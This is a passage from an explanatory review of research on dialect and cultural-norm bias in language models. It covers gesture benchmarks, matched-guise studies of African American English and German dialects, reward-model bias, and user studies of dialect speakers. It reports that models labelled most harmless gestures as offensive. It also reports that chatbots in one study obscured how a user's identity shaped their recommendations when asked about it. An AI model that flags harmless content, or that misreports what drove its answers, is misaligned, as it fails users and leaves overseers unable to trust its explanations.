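Another weakness of XL-SafetyBench as a guide to manners is that every request in its cultural part contains a problem, so a model that objected to every detail would do well. Researchers also need harmless cases to find out how often a model objects needlessly.

*Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) included both kinds. It covered 288 combinations of 25 gestures and 85 countries, and about five people from the same part of the world judged each one. Crossing one's fingers, for example, is a wish for luck in the United States but can be obscene in Vietnam.

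The language models tested, from 2023 and 2024, caught between 63% and 99% of the offensive gestures but recognized only 1% to 61% of the harmless ones as harmless. The model that caught 99% labeled almost everything offensive. GPT-4o, which judged from pictures, caught 87% of the offensive gestures and recognized 42% of the harmless ones as harmless.

The models were much less cautious when the question didn't mention offence. The researchers showed GPT-4o a gesture and asked, for instance, whether it was a good way to wish someone luck in Vietnam. In 83% of cases where the gesture was locally offensive, GPT-4o approved it. GPT-4o therefore warned too often when asked about offence and too rarely when asked about anything else. If it treated words the same way, it might advise against harmless slang when a user asks whether it's rude, but put a slur in Sam's text without comment.

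### One correct answer per country

All these tests except the survey comparison by Eriksson and colleagues give each country a single correct answer, and sometimes very few people decide what it is. In the gesture study, a gesture counted as offensive in a country if three of the five raters objected to it or if one called it hateful. The raters came from 51 countries, so at least 34 of the 85 countries studied had no rater from there. The raters judged whether other people might take offence, not whether they would themselves.

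Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas describes only the dominant customs in each country. An Egyptian who always clears the plate at a friend's house would give the wrong answer to the question about Michael's dinner. Native Persian speakers did not give the expected answer in nearly one in five of the role-plays that called for taarof. A model could earn a perfect score on such a test and still misjudge a large minority of the people in the culture being tested. Eriksson and colleagues asked models to predict an average rating, which avoids a false choice between "yes" and "no", though an average can still hide a split within the country.

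Country-level benchmarks can also miss differences between communities within a country. Choi and colleagues note that XL-SafetyBench does not systematically cover regional dialects, so its American scores can't show whether a model understands how AAE speakers use "ass". Grouping conversations by language can likewise obscure differences between countries. In *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) built 10,800 conversations about social norms in English, Chinese and Korean, and they point out that the English ones mainly reflect American norms rather than British or Australian ones.

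There are more detailed tests of vocabulary within a single language. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) covers 934 items, such as the word for a car ("coche" in Spain, "carro" in much of Latin America). A model could get all of these right without knowing which jokes a Chilean would find insulting. Choi and colleagues plan to compare countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

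None of these tests covers Sam's text, which involves an American word, a reader who may be British and a user who hasn't asked about offence. XL-SafetyBench comes closest, but Britain isn't one of its ten countries. XL-SafetyBench and the taarof test also score only one reply to each request, although in real life taarof takes several rounds of offering and refusing. These tests don't measure how well a chatbot would adjust if a user objected to its first reply.

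Rao and colleagues propose letting users specify their own norms. A user could write, for example, "Swearing is fine, but no jokes about disability." The results give developers a practical reason to allow this, since models were much better at applying a stated rule than at inferring one from a country's name.

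## Controlled experiments: how models treat people who write in a dialect

A chatbot that follows local conduct norms should change only its manners. If a user writes in African American English (AAE), the chatbot might let "ass" pass without comment, but it should give the same career advice it gives anyone else. Researchers can test whether models meet this standard by changing the dialect of a message while keeping its content fixed. In these experiments, models also change their ratings of how educated, trustworthy and employable the writer is.

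### The matched-guise test

In a matched-guise test, a method older than language models, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. In the most controlled version, one person records both, so the voice can't explain any difference in the judgments. Listeners in such tests attach racial stereotypes to speakers of African American English even when nobody has told them the speakers' race.

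Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test for language models:

1. They took 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".
2. They put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be".
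3. They recorded how likely the model was to continue with each adjective on a list, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".
4. They compared the two versions and averaged the differences over all the pairs. They also used several wordings of the sentence, because small changes in wording can alter a model's predictions.

The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the AAE version and 0.1% after the standard one. The ratio is 2, so the score is about 0.69. A score of zero means that dialect made no difference, and a negative score means that the model linked the word more strongly with standard English.

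Nothing in the prompt mentions race, and both versions mean the same thing, so any consistent difference comes from the dialect. The researchers also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects. This was less controlled but more realistic, because people who write differently also write about different things. The results were similar.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took the adjectives from surveys, starting in 1933, in which Americans picked five words to describe various ethnic groups. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with the prompts. When the researchers asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, these were "passionate",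 "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When they gave it AAE tweets without mentioning race, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

The models' associations with AAE were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that the surveys had recorded. That comparison somewhat favors the people surveyed, some of whom may have held back because they were asked openly about a racial group, while the models were tested covertly. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to give people the same tweets. A top-five list also shows only which adjectives gained most from the change of dialect, and even the largest gain could be small. But the contrast between GPT-4's two lists doesn't depend on the surveys, and a developer who tested the model only with direct questions about Black Americans would have missed its negative associations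 with AAE.

The researchers then asked the models to match the writers with occupations. The jobs least associated with AAE, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a university degree. Those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard. The strength of the association with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige between jobs.

In two further experiments, the models judged imaginary defendants using only one text each defendant had written. They convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAE and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAE texts and 22.8% with standard English texts. The rates should have been the same for both dialects, because a defendant's dialect is no evidence of guilt. These figures don't predict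 real sentences, however, since no court would decide a case this way.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models respond badly to any text that departs from standard English. They tried other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text containing random errors, and neither accounted for the results. Individual features of AAE, such as "finna" ("about to"), triggered the stereotypes by themselves, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

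### How ChatGPT answered ten varieties of English

Chatbots usually answer people instead of rating their character. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, studied the answers. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English, on everyday subjects such as travel tips. They chose ten distinctive features of each variety and counted how often these appeared in the messages and in the replies:

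| Variety | Features in replies, as a share of those in messages |
|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% |
| Standard British | 72% |
| Indian | 16% |
| Nigerian | 13% |
| Kenyan | 10% |
| Irish | 4% |
| AAE, Scottish, Singaporean | 3% each |
| Jamaican | 2% |

The British figure overstates how much distinctively British English GPT-3.5 kept, because eight of the nine British features that survived are also grammatical in American English. British spelling appeared in 45% of the British messages but only about 5% of the replies. GPT-3.5 therefore wrote in something close to a single American default. That isn't necessarily a fault, since people may not want a chatbot to write in their dialect.

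The researchers also asked native speakers of each variety to rate the replies on five-point scales. Replies to the other eight varieties rated 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension of the message than replies to the two standard varieties. However, replies to AAE rated no worse for stereotyping than replies to standard English. Raters also found the replies to the eight varieties about 10% more respectful, which is hard to reconcile with the other ratings. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that some people may hear standard English as respectful.

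The Scottish messages were letters, the Singaporean ones were texts and the British ones came from Reddit, and different people rated each variety. Because this was not a matched-guise test, some of the gaps could reflect the messages or the raters rather than the dialects. But the ratings came from the people a chatbot would be trying to please, and a list of adjectives can't replace those ratings.

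Fleisig and colleagues also told the models to match the style of the message, which is roughly what mirroring would involve. With this instruction, GPT-3.5's replies became 9% more stereotyping and showed 6% worse comprehension. Its replies to standard and other varieties worsened by similar amounts. GPT-4's imitations showed better comprehension and more warmth than GPT-3.5's but were 18% more stereotyping. The researchers didn't collect ratings of GPT-4 without the instruction, so it isn't clear how much of the stereotyping came from imitation.

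*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models writing in AAE used too little of its grammar and tended to add stereotypes about Black people's upbringing in an extremely positive tone. A positive stereotype could easily pass a check for rude or hostile language.

### German dialects

Dialect and race overlap so heavily in African American English (AAE) that American experiments can't easily separate their effects. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models on seven dialects of Germany, including Bavarian and Low German. They took 350 Wikipedia articles written in dialect and made standard German versions, which a native speaker corrected.

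The researchers gave each model two passages, one in dialect and one in standard German, and varied which was attributed to Writer A and which to Writer B. In one task, the model assigned adjectives to the two writers. In another, it wrote a short profile of each and then made a decision, such as which writer to send to a stall hiring psychiatrists and which to one hiring farmworkers. A score of 1 means every decision followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall preference, and −1 means every decision went against it.

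GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education, which means it followed the stereotype in about 95% of them. Only three of the 120 combinations of model, trait and method in the decision task showed no significant bias. For nearly every trait, random errors in standard German produced less bias than dialect did. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones in the same family.

These scores measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong it is. Because the model had to send one writer to each stall, even a slight preference could produce a score near 1 if it was always in the same direction. A chatbot answering one person doesn't have to choose between people, but an employer's software for ranking applicants does.

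For half of the tests, Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect passages with a description, such as "writes in Alemannic German dialect". Of the 52 decision comparisons that differed significantly, 88% showed more bias with the description than with the dialect itself. Hofmann and colleagues found that naming the group made models' associations more positive, but the group they named was a race. The results may differ because developers have put a lot of effort into preventing insults to racial groups, and probably much less into preventing condescension towards dialect speakers such as Bavarians.

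### Whether newer models still do this

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, such as whether the writer was educated. Each text had an AAE version and a standard one with the same content. The table shows how much the share of "yes" answers changed, on average, when the text was in AAE:

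| Question | Change in percentage points | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The first row is the easiest to excuse, because many American employers do consider AAE unprofessional and a model's answers could reflect that convention without endorsing it. That excuse doesn't work for intelligence. A set of equally casual texts in standard English would have shown how much of the first row's gap comes from informality. Törnberg also created the AAE versions by systematically applying a list of grammatical features, so they may contain more of those features than most people's messages do, which would enlarge the gaps.

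The same 19 models showed the opposite bias when the cue was a name. All of them rated people with Black-sounding names as slightly more hireable than people with white-sounding ones, by an average of 3 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white candidates by about 2 points, while later models had the opposite bias. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the name bias, which auditors could easily see, and left the less visible dialect bias alone. This fits the results, though only the developers could confirm it.

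Other recent experiments found much smaller effects. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models with downloadable weights on 260 sentences and asked about the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives became more likely for AAE and Nigerian Pidgin, but the increases were only modestly larger than the differences caused by trivial changes, such as replacing "likes red" with "likes blue". Both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely for Nigerian Pidgin, which suggests confusion as much as prejudice.

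Törnberg's method may explain part of the difference in size, because a yes-or-no question can turn a slight shift in probability into a complete change of answer. If a model moves from 51% confidence in "yes" to 49% and always gives the likelier answer, the recorded gap is 100 points. Measuring the probabilities would show a gap of two points. Both measures are valid, since real decisions about tenants and applicants also have a cut-off.

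Abdullah and Orji's most useful comparison is between two Nigerian varieties. Compared with standard American English, models linked Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words and Nigerian Standard English, which is used in schools and offices, with fewer. Nationality and race can't explain that difference, so models also seem to respond to a dialect's prestige. But a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, so even though two native speakers checked them, they may not represent how Nigerians actually write.

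Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three somewhat older models to rate tweets for traits such as politeness and intelligence. The gaps between the AAE and standard versions were generally larger when the models saw both together than when they rated them separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger. A chatbot's conversation with one user is closer to the separate condition, where many of the effects were small.

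Dialect also affects how well models solve problems. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models mathematics, logic and planning problems in AAE and standard English. All the model families, including GPT-5.5, were less accurate in AAE. Developers have released newer models since, but the results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 give little reason to think the effects disappear as models improve.

### Where the bias enters

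The text that models learn from includes mockery of African American English (AAE) and little authentic AAE. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites an estimate that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. The share is this low partly because developers filter their training text with programs that score quality and toxicity, which disproportionately remove AAE.

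Toxicity classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. If the labellers marked most tweets containing "ass" as offensive, a classifier will probably flag the harmless "his ass" too. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found the same tendency with all five (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019).

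Two groups of tweets can differ in subject and amount of swearing as well as dialect. Researchers often identify AAE tweets by their vocabulary, as *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) did with the model built by Blodgett and colleagues, so some of the gap may come from what people were saying. That doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Abdullah and Orji cite later research in which classifiers rated AAE as more toxic than standard English with the same meaning, even after standard corrections for bias. Labellers' attitudes also contribute. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2022 finding that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

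Preference training teaches a chatbot to give replies people prefer, usually with a program called a reward model scoring the replies in place of human raters. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on African American English (AAE) than on standard English, and often scored the AAE version of a text lower. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to avoid AAE even if no human rater had objected to it.

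Yang's results for reward models were more mixed. Words found only in AAE scored higher on their own than words found only in standard English. Full answers to problems often scored lower when written in AAE, but the size of the drop depended on the task and the model. A developer therefore can't assume that a particular reward model penalizes AAE, or correct all reward models in the same way.

Preference training can also create disparities between national varieties of English, as Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found when they compared models before and after such training in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. Fleisig and colleagues describe the result as a disadvantage for Indian and Nigerian speakers when the model had to work out what someone in a conversation meant. Such a gap can open even if performance improves for everyone, as long as it improves most for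 Americans.

Training on human feedback improved what models said openly about race. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was built without this training, with GPT-3.5, which had it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the words the models linked with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For the words they linked with African American English (AAE), it was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers note that common training datasets had no examples teaching models to treat speakers of AAE and Standardized American English equally.

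### Telling a service from a stereotype

Some changes in response to dialect are harmless. A user who writes in Scottish English and asks for a good local walk may welcome a suggestion near Glasgow. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied recommendations, where personalization and stereotyping are easy to confuse. Several popular chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations, both when users stated their identity and when their wording implied it. When users asked about this, the chatbots' answers obscured the influence of identity on the recommendations.

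Experiments can help show whether a chatbot that adapts to a user's dialect is serving the user or stereotyping them. Suppose two people ask for a dinner-party playlist, one in AAE and one in standard English, and the chatbot suggests hip hop to the first and jazz to the second. Researchers would start by repeating the request many times in both dialects, in casual standard English, and with typing errors, to check whether AAE itself causes the difference.

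They would then show both playlists, unlabelled and in random order, to people who write in AAE and to people who don't. If 55% of the AAE writers preferred hip hop, compared with 50% of the others, giving hip hop to every AAE writer would please 55 in 100, ten more than giving them all jazz, but would disappoint the other 45. The chatbot could do much better by asking what kind of music the user likes. Even if AAE writers tended to prefer hip hop, the case for using dialect would depend on how much it adds to what the user has said or could easily say.

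Next, both users would say they love country music. If the chatbot then gives them the same playlist, it was using dialect only to fill in missing information. If the AAE writer still gets more hip hop, the chatbot is giving the stereotype more weight than the user's stated preference.

Researchers would also check whether dialect changes things it shouldn't, such as the accuracy of medical advice, the salary in a negotiation script or the ambition of career suggestions, though a playlist can vary without much harm. Finally, they would ask the chatbot why it chose the music. If it denied that dialect played a part, users would have no way to correct a bad guess.

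The same procedure works for conduct norms. If a user writes "his ass was late again" and the chatbot answers without a warning about language, AAE speakers would probably rate that as helpful. Most of them probably wouldn't rate it as helpful if the chatbot also started swearing, used shorter words or treated the user as less capable.

### Using dialect on purpose

A developer might tell a model, "If the user writes in AAE, don't comment on mild swearing." To follow this rule, the model has to recognize the dialect and let it influence the reply. Dialect biases arise the same way. Models' internal states contain information about dialect. Yang trained a simple program to read the internal states of nine models as they answered reasoning problems, and it could tell with at least 99% accuracy whether a problem was in AAE or standard English. The rule tells the model to use this information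 when responding to swearing, but doesn't stop it from affecting the rest of the reply.

A rule or saved profile that mentions AAE could also make matters worse, because it names the dialect. Bui and colleagues found that naming a German dialect usually increased bias. Kondapally and colleagues found the same for AAE in two of their three models when they showed the tweets side by side, but when the models rated tweets separately, the labels reduced bias in two models. In two small models, Haq and Saldías found that stating that the user was Black made refusals more common, while an instruction in AAE made refusals very rare but the replies more negative in tone. They used only one AAE sentence, so its slang may have mattered more than its dialect.

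In most of these experiments, the models rated or sorted people. None tested whether a rule about swearing also affects, for example, the career advice the same user gets. So there is good reason to suspect such a rule would have side effects, but no direct evidence. Dropping the rule would not make the model neutral either, because models already react to dialect.

Supporters of adaptation can argue from that last point that models already vary with dialect in ways that nobody chose and few developers measure. With a deliberate rule, auditors could at least check whether models change as intended. The history of hiring bias gives this argument some support. If Törnberg's explanation is right, developers removed the penalty for Black-sounding names once people began testing for it. But they seem to have replaced it with a smaller bias in the other direction, so audits have to look for errors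 in both directions.

To show that a deliberate adaptation rule is safe, a developer would need to list in advance what it may change, then run matched-guise tests with and without it. Warnings about "ass" should become rarer for AAE writers. Gaps between dialects in intelligence ratings, job suggestions, refusals and accuracy should not grow, and should preferably shrink. The tests would need a great many messages written by real AAE speakers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used more than 24,000 pairs of applications per model to measure gaps of about two percentage points. Developers would also have to repeat the tests for each new model, since the direction of a bias can change between versions.

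Attempts to remove dialect bias through training and prompting have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give both dialect versions of a tweet the same scores. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap in scores between versions shrank for about half of the 12 traits and grew for others. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), telling models to reason step by step reduced dialect bias in Claude Haiku and Phi-4 Mini but increased it in Llama 3.2. If developers can't reliably get a model to ignore dialect, they should be cautious about assuming it will use dialect for only one purpose.

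For some conduct norms, developers can avoid the risk of inferring a user's dialect by basing the rule on what the words mean in the sentence. For example, a rule that treats "his ass" as harmless whenever the sentence is harmless would give speakers of African American English (AAE) most of the benefit of a dialect-specific rule, and it would work for everyone else who uses the phrase. Developers would still have to test the rule on AAE, because a classifier that misreads the dialect could apply it unevenly.

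## User studies: what dialect speakers want from a chatbot

Even if developers removed all of their models' bias against people who write in a dialect, they would still need to know whether those people want a chatbot to change its manner for them. Researchers have asked AAE speakers, users of queer slang and speakers of German dialects versions of this question. Many respondents want a chatbot to understand their dialect, but fewer want it to reply in that dialect.

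### When matching someone's speech goes wrong

The social psychologist Howard Giles began developing communication accommodation theory in the 1970s to explain why people change how they talk depending on who is listening. People often make their accent, speed and vocabulary more like the other person's, which usually makes them seem friendlier. They may also make their speech less similar to stress that they belong to a different group.

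Listeners respond to the motive they perceive as well as to the words. A shopkeeper who picks up a little of a customer's accent may seem warm, but one who puts on the full accent will probably seem to be mocking the customer. People can also adapt to a stereotype instead of a person. A sharp-witted 80-year-old is likely to feel patronized by a nurse who uses short words and a sing-song voice, even if the nurse means well.

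A chatbot that guesses that a user speaks AAE and answers in AAE has much more room to go too far than one that mirrors the words the user has typed. It moves towards the speech of a group, which this user may not have used in the conversation at all.

### Chatbots that write in AAE

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that used AAE at different strengths. They took 100 conversations that a language model had written, covering customer service, shopping, healthcare, education and companionship. They then used versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Llama to rewrite the chatbot's side in light, medium or heavy AAE, aiming to keep the content the same. Twelve university students who speak AAE in their daily lives read the conversations and rated the chatbots for qualities such as warmth, trustworthiness and suitability for the role.

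Standard American English did best on all three, and ratings of the AAE chatbots fell as the dialect got heavier. Still, the students generally rated the AAE chatbots above the midpoint for warmth and trustworthiness, and on average they found none of them offensive. When asked whether they would rather talk to the AAE chatbot than the original, their answers were closer to neutral, except for heavy AAE, which they disliked.

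Some of that dislike probably comes from how the researchers produced heavy AAE. They instructed the models to write speech that people unfamiliar with AAE would find hard to understand, and the results preserved the original meaning less well. They also told the models to sound like a middle-aged woman, but raters commented that most sounded like a young man.

Besides dialect, the rewriting also changed forms of address, which are conduct norms. In published examples, Claude calls a student struggling with maths "baby", and a hotel's chatbot calls a guest "baby girl". Plenty of people would dislike that from a tutor or a receptionist in any dialect, so the ratings can't separate a dislike of AAE from a dislike of overfamiliar chatbots.

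The user writes standard English throughout these examples, so the AAE chatbot diverges from the user's wording, in the sense used in accommodation theory. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of a chatbot that infers a user's dialect from something other than the conversation, but not of one that mirrors the user's writing.

The students also disagreed with each other a good deal. Those who liked the idea of an AAE chatbot before seeing any examples gave quite different ratings from those who didn't. Finch and colleagues suggest offering AAE as an option, which would also remove the need to guess.

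### Trust and reliance

A much larger experiment measured what people did as well as what they said. Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, recruited 498 Black Americans who speak AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who use queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about them, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. For each question, they could use an AI agent's response or work out the answer themselves. One of the two agents wrote in standard English, and the other wrote in the participant's own dialect or slang.

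Participants saw only a friendly, moderately confident phrase from the agent, not its answers, so they had to judge it by its wording. The table gives the differences between the two agents in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour standard English, and an asterisk marks differences that chance would not easily explain. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang users |
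|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the agent | 0.12* | 0.08 |
| Trust | 0.19* | −0.03 |
| Satisfaction | 0.20* | 0.07 |
| Less frustration | 0.21* | 0.25* |
| Sense of connection | −0.05 | −0.23* |
| Overall preference | 0.44* | 0.01 |

AAE speakers clearly preferred the standard English agent, although it changed their behaviour only slightly. Queer slang users had no overall preference. They felt more connected to the agent that used their slang but also found it more frustrating. A developer who measured only connection would have approved the queer slang agent and missed the frustration.

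These figures leave out nearly a fifth of the participants, who didn't clearly recognize the difference between the agents. Some of the AAE may have been unconvincing. GPT-4 produced it by translating standard phrases, and the researchers kept phrases that at least four out of five checkers identified as AAE. For the queer slang, they asked GPT-4 to imitate celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul. The two groups therefore reacted to very different kinds of writing, and the contrast between them may be due as much to the phrases as to the communities.

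### Mockery, clarity and "proper" English

Basoah and colleagues think AAE speakers preferred standard English mainly because the agent couldn't use AAE naturally or respectfully. They also suggest that people saw the agent as claiming an identity it doesn't have. Some comments support this. One participant wrote that the agent's AAE "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another objected to AI using AAE when its programmers aren't Black.

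But such complaints were uncommon. The researchers labelled only 1.4% of the AAE speakers' comments as calling the AAE agent disrespectful and 3.4% as calling it unnatural. Far more comments praised the standard English agent for being easy to understand (15.6%) or formal (11.6%). Among queer slang users, 5.3% of comments called the slang disrespectful, while 32% expressed positive feelings about it. One wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Fear of mockery probably helps explain AAE speakers' preference, but many participants seem to have wanted a clear, businesslike answer to a factual question.

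The task can't fully explain the preference either, since Finch and colleagues found a lean towards standard English in all five of their settings, including companionship. Another influence is the low status of AAE. One participant wrote that the AAE agent sounded as if it didn't know "how to speak proper English". AAE has its own consistent grammar, so this comment reflects what schools and employers have taught people about the dialect. How much such a learned preference should count is an ethical question, but it also makes the results less stable, because a generation that grew up hearing AAE from newsreaders and doctors might answer differently.

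People who have often heard outsiders imitate them may also expect mockery from a chatbot, and better models wouldn't necessarily change that. Novelty could have raised or lowered the ratings, since someone may enjoy being called "diva" by a chatbot at first but be tired of it after a month. Both experiments used fixed replies, so participants couldn't ask the chatbot to stop.

### Being understood and being answered

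Someone who wants a chatbot to "respect my dialect" might mean any of these:

- It should understand me when I use the dialect.
- It should answer me in the dialect.
- It should judge my manners by the norms of people who speak it.

A survey of German dialect speakers shows how far apart the wishes to be understood and to be answered can be. Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, asked 327 speakers of dialects and regional languages related to German which technologies they would find useful. The figures are percentages in favour:

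| Technology | Understands dialect | Answers in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant, such as Siri | 71 | 48 |
| Chatbot | 52 | 34 |

At least 23% of respondents must therefore have wanted an assistant to understand their dialect without favouring one that speaks it. Several worried that a machine would get their particular dialect wrong. Even a spellchecker was opposed by 59% of respondents, some of whom said it might replace their local words with an arbitrary standard version.

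Assistants were probably more popular than chatbots because people mainly speak these dialects, and 53% of respondents considered theirs unsuitable for writing. Someone who finds it awkward to speak standard German at home may still find it normal to type in it.

Opinions also varied by region. In Switzerland, where dialect has high prestige, 87% wanted assistants that understood it. Speakers of Low German, a declining regional language of northern Germany and the Netherlands, were keener than other Germans and Austrians on chatbots that answer in it. Some may have been thinking more about keeping the language alive than about how a chatbot should behave.

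The sample was not representative, because Blaschke and colleagues recruited partly through dialect and heritage societies, and about a third of the respondents were active in preserving their dialect. These activists were more enthusiastic about chatbots that answer in dialect, so the share of all dialect speakers who want one may be lower than the survey's 34%. The survey also asked whether a technology would be useful, not whether respondents would use it.

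Other evidence supports putting understanding first. Finch and colleagues cite earlier research in which AAE speakers found chatbots unaccommodating, and were reluctant to adopt them, because the chatbots couldn't understand or use the dialect. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026), a study of bias in voice assistants, one participant called it "very rude" that an assistant asked a user to repeat a request "in English". The participant was objecting to the assistant's conduct, but the assistant wouldn't have needed to ask if it had understood the user.

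In that study, participants who used voice-altering software trusted the assistant less than people who only observed it, with average ratings of 1.33 and 3.44. The students who rated Finch and colleagues' chatbots were also observers, reading somebody else's conversation. They might have reacted more strongly, for or against, if the chatbot had been talking to them.

A chatbot can also answer in a dialect without using all of its features. *DialectLLM* asked native speakers of six varieties of English, including Irish, Indian and Nigerian, to compare two kinds of reply. Both used local spelling and vocabulary, such as the Irish "hot press" for a linen cupboard. One used the full range of the variety's grammar, and the other used only the grammatical features that native linguists considered suitable for a chatbot. People preferred the reply with the selected features in about 81% of comparisons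 and the one with the full grammar in about 4%.

The linguists excluded some features that they considered common. For example, all of them said that people often use "like" as a filler but that a chatbot shouldn't. So an accurate description of how a community talks is a poor guide to how its members want a machine to talk to them. This comparison had no standard American option, so it doesn't show that people want local vocabulary at all. But writing "hot press" to someone who has just used the phrase seems unlikely to bother anyone.

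### Swearing and teasing

None of the dialect studies by Finch, Basoah, Blaschke and their colleagues asked people whether a chatbot should follow their community's conduct norms. Someone who doesn't want a chatbot to write African American English may still be annoyed when it objects to their writing "his ass". The preference for standard English in replies is therefore weak evidence against relaxing a chatbot's rules on what users may write.

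Shippy, Zhang and Fitter (2025) tested swearing more directly in *Oh F\*\*k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* They showed Americans videos of a robot bumping into a table, knocking over a cup or dropping a pen. The robot then stayed silent, said something mild such as "Oops", or swore.

Among 76 students, the swearing robot seemed funniest and closest to the viewer, but it also caused more discomfort and was less likeable than the mild one. The students objected mostly to a curse that used God's name, and without that video they found the swearing and mild robots about equally likeable. A broader sample of 98 American adults found the swearing robot no funnier than the mild one and liked it less, even without the religious curse. When 52 people met a robot in person, its swearing made no clear difference compared with a mild exclamation, but with 17 or 18 people per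 version, the study could have detected only a large difference.

One participant in the in-person test said afterwards, "I actually didn't like it and I am a swearer." A chatbot that mirrored users' language would probably get this person's preference wrong. The robot was also cursing its own clumsiness, which is one of the most harmless kinds of swearing, and people might react quite differently to a chatbot that swore about their work or friends.

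Some people want rude chatbots. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes young users of Character.AI, a service for talking with fictional characters, who enjoyed insulting and teasing the characters and tried to get them to swear. But these users were deliberately playing a game, and that is much better evidence of what they wanted than their dialect would be.

In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people about AI companions with an assigned race. Some disliked overt racial signalling but still expected the companion's replies to be culturally distinctive. A developer couldn't satisfy them simply by making the companion use more or less dialect.

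Neither the robot experiments nor the Character.AI study compared regions, so they can't show whether Britons and Americans want different rules on swearing. Researchers could test separately whether people want replies in their dialect and whether they want to be judged by its norms. For example, AAE speakers could write their own complaints about a landlord, using "his ass" if they like. The chatbot would reply in AAE or in standard English, each with or without a comment on the language. If people preferred standard English without the comment, developers would know to relax the rule on swearing without changing the chatbot's dialect.

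### Preferences between and within countries

Much larger datasets record which chatbot replies people choose, though mostly on matters other than manners. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models, mainly about values and controversial subjects. In the opening turn, each person rated up to four replies from different models.

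The models' popularity varied by region. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among people in Asia than overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. But the ranking near the top also changed when the researchers repeatedly drew random groups of 100 participants, so some of the regional shifts could be due to chance.

Americans didn't agree with each other either. When the most popular model in the American sample competed with three others chosen at random, it had about a 45% chance of being rated highest. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, so people share some tastes, but most Americans would still have preferred one of the other three replies. Kirk and colleagues also found that the priorities people stated in an initial survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices. A setting that users fill in once, before seeing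 any replies, may therefore be a poor guide to what they'll like.

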